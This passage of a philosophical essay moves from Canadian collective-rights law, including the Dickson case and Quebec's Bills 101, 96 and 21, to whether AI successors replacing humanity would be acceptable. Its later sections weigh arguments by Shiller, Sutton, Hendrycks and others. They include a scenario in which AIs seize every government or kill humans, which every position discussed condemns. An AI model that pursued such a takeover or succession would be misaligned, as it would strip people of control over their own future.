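Of the decisions discussed here, the Vuntut Gwitchin decision gives a group the strongest claim against its own member. JFK Law's *Reconciling the individual with the collective* quotes the majority as saying that when individual and collective rights conflict, section 25 "requires the collective Indigenous right to take precedence," even over a member. Once the Vuntut Gwitchin had shown an irreconcilable conflict with a right that section 25 protects, they did not have to show that a milder residence rule would have failed. Quebec never had that advantage. In Ford it had to show that French-only signs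 were proportionate to the aim of protecting French, and it failed.

The shield has limits, because the majority told judges to ask whether anything restricts the collective interest, according to Law360's *Supreme Court of Canada rules Charter applies to First Nation government*. Canada's constitution separately guarantees Aboriginal and treaty rights equally to men and women, so a rule like the one that excluded Lovelace would be much harder to defend. The Federal Court has since applied the majority's approach to three more disputes over First Nations elections, which Watson Hamilton, Hamilton and Koshan discuss.

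The right in *Dickson* belongs to a people as a body, which is or is close to Jones's corporate conception. But the judges based it on the place of Indigenous peoples in Canadian history and law. They did not say that groups in general have interests of their own. Their reasoning would be consistent with Hartney's view that such rights ultimately matter because of the people who live under them. The rule also restricted Dickson less than a schooling rule restricts a family. She remained a citizen and could live where she liked, but she could not hold a council seat while she lived in Whitehorse.

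### The francophone parents' case

Section 25 does not cover French Quebec, and no other provision gives francophones there that kind of collective right. The Supreme Court of Canada still had to judge the claim that mattered most to Appiah, which came from parents in the French-speaking majority who wanted their children schooled in English. In *Gosselin v. Quebec* (2005), a group of mostly francophone families argued that Bill 101 discriminated against them because it admitted children to publicly funded English schools based on a parent's education.

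The court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that the constitution reserves minority-language schooling for certain families, and that members of the majority cannot use the right to equality to undo that compromise. It also observed that if francophones could enroll freely, they might outnumber English-speakers in the minority's schools and turn those schools into places of assimilation. The judges defended the rule partly for the sake of the English-speaking community, and did not have to decide whether the survival of French would by itself justify turning the francophone parents away.

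Other parents got around the rule by briefly sending a child to an unsubsidized English private school, which qualified the child and any siblings for English public schools. Quebec closed this route in 2002. In *Nguyen v. Quebec* (2009), the Supreme Court accepted the aim of protecting French but found the measure excessive because it disregarded the private schooling however long it had lasted. The next year, the province replaced the measure with a points system based on each child's record. In both cases the court treated the survival of French much as it had in *Ford*, as an important purpose that Quebec had to pursue without violating individuals' schooling rights.

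### What Bill 101 changed

Quebec's official school statistics count allophone pupils, who include most immigrants' children and some children from families long settled in the province. About 15 percent of them attended French schools in 1971 and about 20 percent in 1976, the year before Bill 101. By the mid-1990s the share was nearly 80 percent, and by 2015 it was close to 90 percent. The share rose gradually because the law let children already in English schools stay there, and their own children later qualified too.

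Bill 101 caused most of this change. Before 1977 four allophone families in five used English schools, and afterward new arrivals had little choice but to use French ones. Immigration also changed after 1978, when Quebec gained a large role in selecting its own immigrants and began to favor those who knew French. Many newcomers arrived from Haiti, Lebanon and North Africa, and some of these families would have chosen French schools anyway. But the law did not apply to the colleges that Quebecers attend after secondary school, and a substantial minority of allophones who had studied in French switched to English there. This suggests that English still attracted allophones, and that without the law many more children would have attended English schools from the start.

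The rule that kept francophones out of English schools had a much smaller direct effect. In the early 1970s only about 2 percent of pupils with French as their mother tongue attended English schools, so most francophone families continued as before. Appiah objected to this part of the law in particular. It is the part most open to the freedom objection, but it added the fewest pupils to French schools. A defender can answer that the 2 percent might have grown as more francophones saw an advantage in English, as in the earlier example of a million families. Nobody can check this, because the law took effect before any such growth occurred.

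Schooling is only a step toward la survivance. Statistics Canada found that among allophones who had come to speak mainly French or English at home, 39 percent had adopted French in 1996, 46 percent in 2001 and 51 percent in 2006. These figures include older people who arrived before Bill 101, so they understate the effect on those who went through French schools. Still, they show that a child can spend eleven years in a French school and later raise a family in English. The share of newcomers' children who take up French must therefore be well below the 90 percent who study in it.

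The share of Quebecers who spoke mainly French at home changed little over thirty years, from about 81 percent in 1971 to about 83 percent in 2001. By a stricter count, which leaves out people who use two languages equally, the share was 79 percent in 2016 and 77.5 percent in 2021. The recent decline is due more to immigration than to francophones giving up French, which very few in Quebec do. The number of people who speak mainly French at home was still rising in 2021 even as their share fell, so the same census can be cited as evidence of growth or decline.

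The early stability was also due to English speakers leaving Quebec, which raised the share of French without adding French speakers. Between 1976 and 1981, about 106,000 more people with English as their mother tongue left for other provinces than arrived from them. Some left because of the language law, others because they feared independence or saw better jobs in Toronto.

The law's effect on work is harder to judge, because the census did not ask about the language of work until 2001. In 2021 about 80 percent of Quebec's workers mainly used French on the job, a slightly smaller share than twenty years earlier. After the 1960s francophones closed much of the earnings gap with anglophones, and a francophone no longer needs English for most senior posts. Bill 101 probably helped, but the gap was already closing before 1977, as francophones stayed in school longer and both the provincial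 government and francophone-owned firms expanded.

School rules don't change the number of births. Quebec's fertility rate was about 1.33 children per woman in 2024, or roughly 0.67 children per member in the earlier model. At that rate, each generation is a third smaller than the last, even if every child of French-speaking parents keeps the language. To stay the same size, the group would have to recruit newcomers equal to a third of its membership every generation. French Quebec's survival therefore depends increasingly on people with no French Canadian ancestors.

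### Language law since 1990

Quebecers voted on sovereignty for a second time in 1995, and the No side won by about one percentage point. By then the dispute over signs had become much less intense, because Quebec had given up its French-only rule. In *Communications Nos. 359/1989 and 385/1989* (1993), the UN Human Rights Committee upheld a complaint by three English-speaking Quebecers, John Ballantyne, Elizabeth Davidson and Gordon McIntyre. The committee held that a state may choose an official language but may not stop people from using another in private life, including commerce, and it did not think that protecting francophones required such a ban. It also held that English-speaking Quebecers could not rely on article 27, because English speakers are a majority in Canada as a whole.

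The next large change was Bill 96, which the legislature passed in May 2022 under the Coalition Avenir Québec, a nationalist party that did not seek independence. It extended the francization program to firms with 25 to 49 employees and tightened the rules on shop signs. Once immigrants had been in Quebec for six months, government offices could write to them only in French, with exceptions for matters such as health and public safety. The law also limited English-language colleges to 17.5 percent of total college enrollment. The government shielded the law in advance with the notwithstanding clause.

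The college limit comes closer to what Habermas and Appiah feared than Bill 101's rule for six-year-olds does. Students enter these colleges at about seventeen, when they have plans of their own and may have spent eleven years in French schools. If one of them wants to study physics in English and can't get a place, the province has interfered with a considered choice. However, the limit rations places that English-speaking students also need, and does not forbid the choice.

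Bill 96 also inserted two statements into the Constitution Act, 1867, Canada's founding constitutional text: that Quebecers form a nation, and that French is Quebec's only official language and the common language of that nation. Lawyers disagree about their legal effect and whether Quebec could add them by itself. The phrase "common language" is closer to the democratic argument that Chénier found in Taylor's later writing than to the older talk of survival.

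In October 2025 the same government introduced a bill to give Quebec its own written constitution. It referred to collective rights of the Quebec nation and named French and state secularism among the province's fundamental characteristics. It would have let the legislature declare that a law protects the nation, and barred certain publicly funded bodies from using public money to challenge such a law in court. The bill came closer than Bill 101 to treating the nation as a holder of rights. Its drafters did not explain whether these rights belonged to the nation as a single body or to its citizens jointly. The difference mattered because the restriction on lawsuits would have weakened the position of citizens who thought the legislature had misjudged what the nation needed.

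The party behind the bill lost all its seats in the election of October 5, 2026. The Parti Québécois, which had passed Bill 101, won 59 of the 127 seats and formed a minority government, according to CP24's *Leaders react as Parti Québécois forms minority government* (2026). The Liberals won 40, the Conservatives 19 and Québec solidaire nine. The Parti Québécois still wants independence. Global News' *PQ leader says referendum not immediate priority* (2026) reported, however, that its leader, Paul St-Pierre Plamondon, did not consider a referendum an immediate priority and named homelessness and the cost of living instead.

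### The secularism judgment

On November 27, 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on Bill 21, another law from the same period. The judgment concerns religious symbols and the notwithstanding clause, not language. The law, which Quebec passed in 2019, forbids public school teachers, police officers, prosecutors and some other public employees to wear religious symbols at work. A Muslim teacher, for example, may not wear a headscarf in class. Its preamble refers to balancing the collective rights of the Quebec nation against individual rights and freedoms. The legislature used the notwithstanding clause to protect the law before any court had examined it, and later renewed the protection.

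Seven judges of the Supreme Court of Canada heard *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026). According to the court's own summary, six held that Quebec had used the clause validly. Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote that a legislature need not show an important purpose or wait for a court to rule first. The court held, by four votes to three, that judges may still declare such a law inconsistent with the Charter, but it made no such declaration about the ban on symbols. All seven judges struck down a ban on face coverings for members of the legislature because it violated democratic rights that the clause cannot override.

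English-language school boards had asked for an exemption under the constitutional right to minority schooling. CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law* (2026) reports that the judges refused it by five votes to two. They also held, by four to three, that the guarantee of equality between men and women only guides the interpretation of other rights and could not defeat the law.

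The ruling on the clause still matters for language, since Bill 96 also invokes the clause in advance. A government that invokes it does not have to pass the proportionality test that Quebec failed in Ford. The legislature then decides whether a collective goal justifies limiting free expression or religious freedom, and most of the voters who elect it belong to the group whose goal it is. Those voters can remove a government that goes too far, but a religious minority has few votes to use against it.

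### Taylor and his own limit

Taylor had helped shape the debate over this law. In 2007 Quebec's government appointed him and the historian Gérard Bouchard to lead a commission on how public institutions should accommodate religious minorities. Their 2008 report recommended that judges, prosecutors, police officers and prison guards not wear religious symbols, because these officials exercise the state's power to coerce. It would have left teachers, nurses and other public employees free to wear them.

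In February 2017, two weeks after a gunman killed six worshippers at a Quebec City mosque, Taylor withdrew his support for even this limited ban. He wrote in the newspaper *La Presse* that politicians had stretched the recommendation far beyond the commission's intent, and that harassment of Muslims, especially women, had increased after public debate over such bans. Bouchard continued to support the original recommendation. Taylor testified against Bill 21 when the legislature considered it in 2019.

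Taylor's opposition to the law fits the limit he had set on collective goals in *The Politics of Recognition*, where he counted religious practice, but not the language of a shop sign, among the fundamental liberties. A teacher who must choose between her headscarf and her career bears a far heavier burden than a shopkeeper who must put French on his window. The limit therefore rules out a law that a large majority of Quebecers supported and described as an expression of their identity.

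Yet Taylor's route to this position shows how much the limit leaves to judgment. In 2008 he was willing to restrict the religious dress of police officers, so he evidently did not consider religious freedom beyond all restriction. His reason was the appearance of impartiality, not cultural survival, so he never traded religious freedom for a collective goal of the kind he defended for French. When he changed his mind, he appealed mainly to the proposals' effect on Muslims in Quebec. No one could have predicted his position in 2008 or 2017 from his 1992 list of liberties alone.

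Canadian law also differs from Taylor on which rights a government may override. His list of rights that no government may override includes freedom of religion but not a minority's right to its own schools, whereas the notwithstanding clause lets a legislature override the first but not the second. Quebec could therefore lawfully treat a Muslim teacher in a way that Taylor thinks no government may, while the constitution restrained it on schooling, where his account gives little guidance.

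The two laws can also work against each other. Bill 101 required a girl from an Algerian family who arrived in Montreal at age six to attend French schools. If she now wants to teach in one, she would pass the language on to thirty more children every year, and French depends on successors like her to survive. But Bill 21 bars her from the job if she will not take off her headscarf.

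## Humanity as a group whose survival might matter, 2006 to 2026

The thousand members who willingly gave up their culture had neighbors to join, and their grandchildren grew up speaking the neighbors' language. Humanity has no neighbors to join, so if AI systems replaced it, even slowly and without violence, there would be few or no human grandchildren. Someone who thinks a people may give up its language can therefore still object to the end of the species. But they would have to explain why, since no human would be left to suffer from the loss.

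### Loyalty to the species

In *The Human Prejudice*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams (2006), who died in 2003, defends loyalty to humanity. He thinks human beings matter to one another and that this is enough to justify the loyalty. When people hear that someone is trapped in a burning building, they send help without asking how intelligent or self-aware the victim is. Williams denies that human beings matter to the universe, because he thinks the universe has no point of view from which anything could matter.

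The Australian philosopher Peter Singer calls such a preference for humans speciesism, a prejudice like racism. He judges how wrong it is to kill a creature by its mental powers, such as self-awareness, and not by its species. Williams asks why those powers should count if being human doesn't, since people value both. Claiming that a world with such powers in it is simply better brings back the cosmic point of view. Singer answers that suffering is what ultimately matters, and that persons can suffer in special ways. Williams replies that anyone who felt all the world's suffering as vividly as their own would want to annihilate the planet. This reply works only against someone who counts suffering and ignores happiness, because a utilitarian who counts both might prefer to fill the planet with happier creatures.

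Williams also contrasts the preference for humans with racism. When racists had to justify themselves, they made false claims about other people's intelligence or morals, whereas people who favor humans seldom offer any further reason. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected that racists could equally have treated race as a reason that needs no support. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked in practice, and that people can hold an attitude deeply even if other beings might lack it. This is a fair reading of Williams, but a deeply held attitude can still be a prejudice, as Williams acknowledged. Williams's stronger argument is that the victims of racism can dispute how others treat them while animals cannot, though this would not help justify favoring humans over an AI system that could argue its own case.

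Williams imagines visitors from space who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural autonomy or attachment to one's own species makes a society unstable, so they propose to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Some people cooperate, while others organize to defend humanity. Williams compares the resisters to a group defending its culture against assimilation, and mentions Basque separatists. He argues that loyalty to one's species is the same kind of ethical idea as loyalty to one's people. Humans rarely need to state it, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

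Williams then supposes the visitors conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. People who accept only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree. If they were reluctant, they could not be sure their reluctance was more than another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

For Williams, the reason to resist is an identity that living people share. This view is closest to the claim that a culture's members have a shared aim, and it does not require humanity to have interests or impersonal value. It also has the same limits as that claim. How much weight loyalty should carry is not fixed, and Williams grants that movements based on loyalty often rely on lies, coercion and violence. The visitors in his example also threaten people who object. If everyone gladly accepted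 AI successors, nobody would be left to resist, though unanimous agreement is much less likely among eight billion people than among a thousand.

Williams notices that critically minded people tend to approve of loyalty within subordinate groups and distrust it within dominant ones. Humans are currently the dominant group, which helps explain why loyalty to the species can look like arrogance. If AI systems came to hold most of the power, the same people might see loyalty to humanity the way they now see a minority's defense of its language.

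### What living people need from the future

Williams says little about why people should care whether anyone comes after them. Scheffler takes up that question in *The Afterlife* (2012), the lectures behind his book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after one dies. He asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects that few would be indifferent and many would lose interest in much of what they do. For example, a cancer researcher may gladly work toward a cure she doesn't expect to see, but she would have little reason to do so if nobody would be alive to use it.

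The asteroid scenario is horrifying partly because everyone's children and friends die. To set those deaths aside, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's 1992 novel in which humans have been infertile for more than twenty-five years. Nobody in the novel has to die early, yet James portrays a world of apathy and despair, which Scheffler finds plausible. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. He concludes that in some respects the future birth of strangers matters more to people than their own survival.

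Scheffler connects this with nations and traditions. People take part in traditions partly to preserve what they value beyond their own lifetimes. If their nation outlives them, they can imagine returning in the future and still feeling at home. He thinks some people care about their nation's survival nearly as much as the survival of those they love, which helps explain the force of la survivance. But the cancer researcher's loss of interest does not depend on what happens to her nation, so people seem to want humanity to continue, not only their own group.

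Scheffler's reasons for wanting humanity to survive depend on what living people value. They care about later generations for those generations' own sake, which makes humanity's survival partly a shared aim. Their confidence that those generations will exist also supports the value of what they are doing now, so each of them has a personal interest in humanity's survival. Scheffler mentions the view that human existence has so much impersonal value that any future with people is better than any future without them. He finds it implausible but does not argue against it.

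The conjecture is a prediction about how people would feel, and a novel is weak evidence for it. Scheffler accepts that reactions would vary, especially toward pleasures such as food and music. A nurse who comforts dying patients would probably find her work as worthwhile as before. The prediction is most likely to be right about projects whose benefits are far in the future, which include most efforts to keep a culture going.

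Humanity will end someday whatever people do, so some generation will have to face that loss. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial, because they come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons will probably come to favor ending it. Those generations could then face a tragic conflict between what they owe one another and what is best overall.

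If AI peacefully succeeded humanity, somebody would still be there afterward, unlike in James's novel. How much this would help depends on the project. A cure for cancer would be of no use to machines, but a historian might have artificial readers and a composer artificial listeners. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* uses Scheffler's argument to make a case for creating such beings. It argues that if lives that continue after ours give our own lives meaning, we have reason to make it more likely that such lives will continue. Danaher thinks artificial offspring could be more likely to last than biological children because they could resist disease and infirmity.

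Danaher reaches this conclusion by replacing Scheffler's human beings with "human-like beings," who must perceive the world and value things much as humans do. He says the reason to create artificial offspring is prudential, since they would make present lives more meaningful, and that moral obligations might outweigh it.

Even if Danaher is right, his argument supports having both kinds of descendants. Suppose humans have a 90 percent chance of surviving some long period, artificial offspring have a 95 percent chance, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one survives is then 99.5 percent, and giving up human children would lower it to 95 percent. The argument favors replacement only if the two could not coexist, or if human children took resources that artificial offspring needed.

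### Humanity's final value

Johann Frick asked in "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017) what moral reasons people have to keep humanity going. One possible answer is that they should maximize the number of happy lives ever lived, other things being equal. Frick contrasts this with the view that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that the appropriate response is to try to sustain it. People respond similarly to great works of art and wonders of nature.

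Many people doubt the first answer because they think making people happy is good but adding happy people is neutral. The philosopher John Broome objects that this neutrality is "greedy," because it can cancel out harms. Suppose a policy makes the last million humans miserable and also creates a billion happy AIs. If creating the AIs is neutral, the misery should make the policy bad. Broome argues that on the most plausible account of neutrality, the policy may be no worse than doing nothing. Frick's appeal to final value does not solve this problem for people who believe in neutrality, but it gives them a reason to sustain humanity that doesn't depend on adding happy lives.

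Frick's argument appeals to the value of the group, so it is the closest of these arguments to the group-interest view, although it does not attribute interests to humanity. It also requires some account of what humanity is. The essay *'Humanity'* quotes Frick's scenario in which each generation starts from nothing, unaware that an earlier one existed. The species survives, Frick writes, but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost." The essay comments that humanity here seems almost like a corporate entity, independent of the people who make it up.

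The scenario suggests that part of humanity's value, like a culture's, lies in what one generation hands on to the next. This supports the comparison between humanity and a people, but it also helps the advocates of AI successors, because beings that are not human might preserve some of that value.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues from five main premises that humans should give way to artificial creatures who can live better lives.

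1. People will be able to create artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness and the capacity for love and happiness.
2. They will be able to leave out human failings such as cruelty, disease and decline with age.
3. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those generations are.
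4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would support better lives if people used them for artificial creatures.
5. Humanity could end at little cost to anyone alive, for example through smaller and smaller generations.

Shiller concludes that once the technology exists, humanity should bring about its own extinction. He rules out force and suicide, and he does not want to bar anyone from having children. He leaves open whether replacement is an obligation, but calls it "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species."

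Shiller defends the third premise with the example of pollution. Most people think it wrong to grow rich by leaving later generations a much worse climate. Yet a different policy would have led different people to meet and have children, so those who suffer from the pollution would not have existed under that policy. If people should avoid making the future worse even when no particular person can complain, he sees no good reason why they should not also make it better.

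The view that adding happy people is neutral weakens this argument less than it might seem to. Shiller compares two possible groups of successors and recommends the one that would live better. He likens this to Savulescu's principle that parents should select the child they expect to have the best life. A couple can believe they have no reason to create a happy child and still think that, if they do have a child, they should avoid choosing one who will suffer more.

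Shiller answers several objections by appealing to the designers' freedom to choose what artificial creatures are like. If struggle gives lives depth, designers can build in the right amount, and humans would have to be very lucky to have the ideal amount already. He expects that starting afresh would be easier than perfecting humans through medicine, and human bodies would still need farmland. If variety matters, artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than humans do. A token number of humans could also live on in small communities.

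That last concession would satisfy someone who only wants the species to avoid extinction. But few people who hope humanity will last have a reserve in mind, just as few supporters of la survivance would settle for one French-speaking village. The concession also shows a weakness in any argument from the value of a species, since a few thousand well-protected humans might be enough to preserve that value.

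The fifth premise is open to a more serious challenge. If Scheffler is right, people who know that humanity is ending lose much of what makes their lives worthwhile. Shiller replies that the last humans would have the company of their artificial progeny. That company would comfort them only if they saw the creatures as continuing something they cared about, and they might not see them that way even if the creatures were happy.

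The first premise is uncertain too. Shiller admits that people might never be able to tell whether artificial minds are conscious. If they were not conscious, replacement would leave a planet on which nothing was good for anyone. Someone who multiplies probabilities by benefits might accept replacement with only a one-in-ten chance that the AIs would be conscious, if their lives would then be twenty times better than human ones. Someone more cautious would refuse, because humans could not reverse the decision once they were gone.

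Shiller suspects that reluctance to accept his conclusion comes from bias, and he compares attachment to one's species with attachment to one's sex, race or subculture. Williams also compares loyalty to humanity with loyalty to a culture, but he does not think such loyalty is merely a bias. Anyone who thinks francophones are entitled to try to keep French alive without proving it better than English should hesitate to dismiss the wish for human descendants as prejudice. But this loyalty has to be weighed against other considerations, which could include the well-being of billions of possible AIs.

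### Heirs to human culture

Some people who work on AI sincerely welcome successors to humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec described future robots as humanity's offspring in *Mind Children* (1988). Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, has argued for accepting succession in talks and interviews since 2023. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because humanity has no single government or shared view that could stop it, researchers will discover how intelligence works, they will go beyond the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He said people can choose whether to see such beings as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by.

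Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur and writer, sets stricter conditions. He thinks the purpose of building advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor," an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future in their place. It would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers. An unconscious system would fail his test however intelligent it was, so he could oppose many successions that Sutton would predict.

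Sutton's four reasons concern whether succession will happen, not whether it would be good. Quebecers who heard forecasts of an English-speaking majority in Montreal did not conclude that they should welcome one. Even if nobody can stop AI development everywhere, governments and companies can still affect how quickly it proceeds and what place it leaves for people.

The claim that AIs would be heirs to human culture has some merit, and it gives a reason to welcome them. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and people select the material and correct the results. Patten judges whether a culture continues by who brings up its successors, whatever their descent. AIs that people trained might therefore count as successors, and so might later AIs that those AIs trained.

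But upbringing normally gives children beliefs and attachments of their own. A system that can write a convincing prayer in any religion may not believe in any of them, in which case it is more like an archive that can answer questions than a believer. The inheritance would also be uneven, since most of the writing used to train the models is in a few large languages. A Machiguenga elder whose people left few written records might reasonably see English-speaking machines as heirs to other cultures, not to his own.

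### Connected well-being

In *Eigenism* (2026), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, presents an argument against replacement in which inheritance is a matter of degree. He treats identity as a pattern of information. A community's pattern includes its laws, shared memories, local history and habits of trust, and different beings can carry more or less of it. He proposes that a community should value each being's well-being in proportion to how much of its pattern that being carries.

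The value of an outcome is S = Σ c(i) × w(i), where w(i) is the well-being of a being i and c(i) is its connectedness to the pattern. An egoist sets c at 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets it at 1 for every creature that can feel. Hendrycks wants something in between. In his simplest version, the pattern consists of separate pieces of information, and all the beings that carry a piece split the credit for it equally. A memory that only one person holds therefore adds much more to her connectedness than a fact that millions know.

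The rule is meant to defeat arguments from numbers alone. Hendrycks imagines a billion humans with deeply fulfilled lives and a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. The AIs have more total well-being, so utilitarianism seems to favor them. But they carry little of the human pattern and must split the credit for what they do carry.

To illustrate the rule, suppose each human has a well-being of 80 and each AI a well-being of 1. General knowledge that every human and every AI holds makes up 10 percent of the human pattern, and only humans carry the rest. The table also includes a case in which the AIs live better than humans and have inherited most of the pattern.

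| Outcome | Total well-being | Connected well-being |
|---|---|---|
| A billion humans at 80 | 80 billion | 80 |
| The same humans plus 100 trillion AIs at 1 | About 100 trillion | About 72 |
| 100 trillion AIs at 1, carrying 10 percent of the pattern | 100 trillion | 0.1 |
| 100 trillion AIs at 100, carrying 90 percent of the pattern | 10,000 trillion | 90 |

The number of AIs hardly affects connected well-being, because a larger population only divides the same credit among more AIs. Hendrycks's argument therefore works against a vast population of barely contented AIs with little connection to humans, but not against happier AIs that have inherited most of what humans would pass on. Those AIs would have a connected well-being of 90, compared with 80 for humans. Even AIs that carried only 10 percent of the pattern would score higher than humans if their well-being exceeded 800.

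Hendrycks could answer that AIs would never inherit so much of the human pattern, because a great deal of it consists of private memories and particular relationships. That may be true, but his proposals would make it less true. He wants AIs to enter society gradually, form lasting relationships with people, and have little autonomy until they are part of the community. The better this worked, the more of the pattern they would carry and the less his formula would count against replacement.

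His theory also weakens the claim of distant human descendants. He holds that connectedness fades as information passes through long chains of transmission, whether through children and grandchildren or through machines. Under his formula, a pattern has value only through the well-being of those who carry it, so a perfect archive of human life would have no value, and humanity as such has no further claim.

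### Evidence about what people think

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, divides philosophical views about human extinction into equivalence, further-loss and pro-extinctionist. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only if the way it comes about is bad. On a further-loss view, the absence of humanity afterward can be an additional loss, while pro-extinctionists think that absence would be an improvement. If successors replaced humanity painlessly and voluntarily, equivalence theorists would have no objection, but further-loss theorists would have to decide whether the successors made up for humanity's absence.

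Public arguments about AI seldom address whether humanity's survival matters beyond the interests of its members. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and causes. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, disagree sharply about the danger, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable.

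These guests are not a sample of the public, and they may agree less than they appear to. Across all the topics Koçak and colleagues studied, speakers left more than two-fifths of their value premises unstated. A guest who calls extinction unacceptable may be thinking of mass death, and might say something different about a last generation that lived comfortably among artificial successors.

Opinion polls have a similar limitation when they measure only how likely or worrying people find an AI catastrophe. A 2019 study by the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber comes closer to the question, though it was not about AI successors. They asked people in Britain and the United States to compare a catastrophe that kills most of humanity with one that kills everyone. Most participants did not think extinction was uniquely bad. More of them judged it uniquely bad when the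 scenario involved less direct harm, or when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences.

This gives Scheffler some support, because people seem to attach more importance to future generations when they are not thinking mainly about violent deaths. It does not show whether conscious AIs would be an acceptable substitute. A survey on that question would have to specify whether the successors were conscious, what they had inherited from humans, and whether any humans remained, since each could change a person's answer.

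## How each position would judge replacement by AI

Whether someone thinks it is permissible for AIs to succeed humanity probably depends on how the succession happens. Three cases are enough to separate the positions on cultural survival. In the chosen ending, people everywhere freely have few or no children, while AI systems carry on human languages and practices. In the drift, companies, governments and media gradually come to be run by and for AIs, and the human population dwindles, without anyone deciding that this should happen. In the takeover, AIs kill humans or strip them of power.

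If humanity chose to let AI replace it, the decline would probably be slow. If each generation were half the size of the one before, a population of eight billion would still number almost eight million after ten generations, or roughly three centuries. A language with 5,000 speakers, shrinking at the same rate, would have about five. Members of small cultures would therefore have to decide long before humanity as a whole did whether to leave their heritage to machines.

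### The takeover

We can safely infer that all the positions would condemn the takeover, and none of these verdicts depends on a theory of culture. Taylor counts life and liberty among the fundamental liberties that no government may infringe, whatever collective goal it pursues. Kymlicka protects cultures because individuals need them in order to choose how to live, so he could not accept killing those individuals or taking their choices away. Habermas and Appiah both start from members' freedom. Among defenders of the group-interest view, Newman would reject any claim that did not serve the members. Jovanović would weigh a people's rights against those of individuals, but it is hard to see how the value of a culture could justify killing the people who live in it.

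AIs could also take people's power without killing them. Suppose they seized every government but ruled kindly, and funded French schools in Montreal and Cree hunting camps on James Bay more generously than any human government had. Both cultures might flourish, but nobody could overrule the AIs or vote them out. Montrealers could object to that even if they had no distinctive culture. Habermas could state the objection most directly, since Montrealers would have had no part in making their laws.

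The dispute about cultural survival therefore affects the verdict only in the cases of the chosen ending and the drift. Every verdict in the table is inferred from what the philosophers wrote about human groups.

| Position | Chosen ending (inferred) | Drift (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Member-based view | Acceptable if the last people keep a secure culture | Wrong once living people lose the institutions they depend on |
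| Survival view | Governments may try to secure human successors, if people still want them | The same, with more reason to act early |
| Freedom objection | Acceptable if people were free to choose otherwise | Wrong if people lose the means to refuse it |
| Group-interest view | Possibly good for a culture that AIs carry better, but bad for humanity if humanity is the group | Bad for existing cultures, unless AIs count as members |

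### The last people and their needs

A defender of the member-based view would judge the chosen ending by how the last people live. An eighty-year-old Cree speaker in the year 2300 needs a doctor, a newspaper and somebody to joke with, all in Cree. If AIs can provide these, she has a secure culture. Nobody is born after her, so no later person lacks one. On Kymlicka's premises, humanity could therefore end this way without wronging anyone.

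The last children are in a worse position than the last old people. A girl born when forty people remain in her valley has hardly anyone her own age to play with and few possible partners. Kymlicka assumes that young people learn what a way of life involves by watching others live it. The girl could watch an AI hunter, but because it does not eat and cannot drown, it would teach her little about what hunting would be like for her.

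She also did not choose to be born among the last. In Kymlicka's shipwreck story, members of the smaller group may claim compensation because they have to spend their resources on coming together. The girl could make a similar claim on whoever controls the world's resources by then. They might bring the remaining children together in a few towns and pay for human teachers. But she could not claim that other people should have had more children for her sake. The member-based view therefore gives people a reason to look after the last generations, but not to make sure that more follow.

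### Securing human successors

Taylor's argument applies only while people hold the aim it defends. If everyone has stopped caring whether humans come after them, they are like the thousand willing members, and replacement frustrates no living person's aim. But people can freely have few children and still want humanity to continue. A couple in Seoul may stop at one child because of rent and school fees, and be sorry that their neighbors are doing the same. They resemble the francophone families who would each gain from choosing an English school but would all lose if French disappeared. Taylor could then support a collective effort to secure human successors.

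The fundamental liberties would limit that effort. A government could pay for child care, build family housing and shorten the working week, but it could not order anyone to have a baby. Taylor's list of fundamental liberties mentions neither reproduction nor schooling, but compulsory pregnancy would invade a woman's liberty far more deeply than a rule about shop signs. Taylor would probably find it easier to accept restrictions on the use of AIs. A law reserving primary teaching for humans would cost school boards money and limit parents' options, but he could class what they lost as a privilege.

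Quebec's aim was to have French-speaking successors, and it is less clear that they have to be human. In the earlier model, suppose that a group of a million has half as many children in each generation, that all of them keep French, and that French-speaking AIs make up the missing numbers. After four generations the group still has a million members, but only 62,500 are human. A government that cared only about the number of speakers would consider this a success, and it would have caused far less political conflict than Bill 101.

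Taylor's account of how people form an identity gives a reason to count some AIs as members and exclude others. In *The Politics of Recognition*, he argues that people acquire the languages in which they define themselves, including the "languages" of art, gesture and love, only through exchanges with others who matter to them. These exchanges continue throughout life, and people go on arguing in their heads with parents who have died. An AI would not have formed an identity in this way by merely absorbing a library of French books, but it might have if it had spent decades among francophones, cared what they thought of it and still answered to them after they died.

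This standard is hard to apply because nobody knows how to tell whether an AI cares about anyone. It also matters to the last humans. Taylor observes that even a solitary artist addresses a future audience. The last human composer could address her work to someone only if she regarded AIs as listeners and not just as equipment for storing her scores.

### AIs as carriers of a culture

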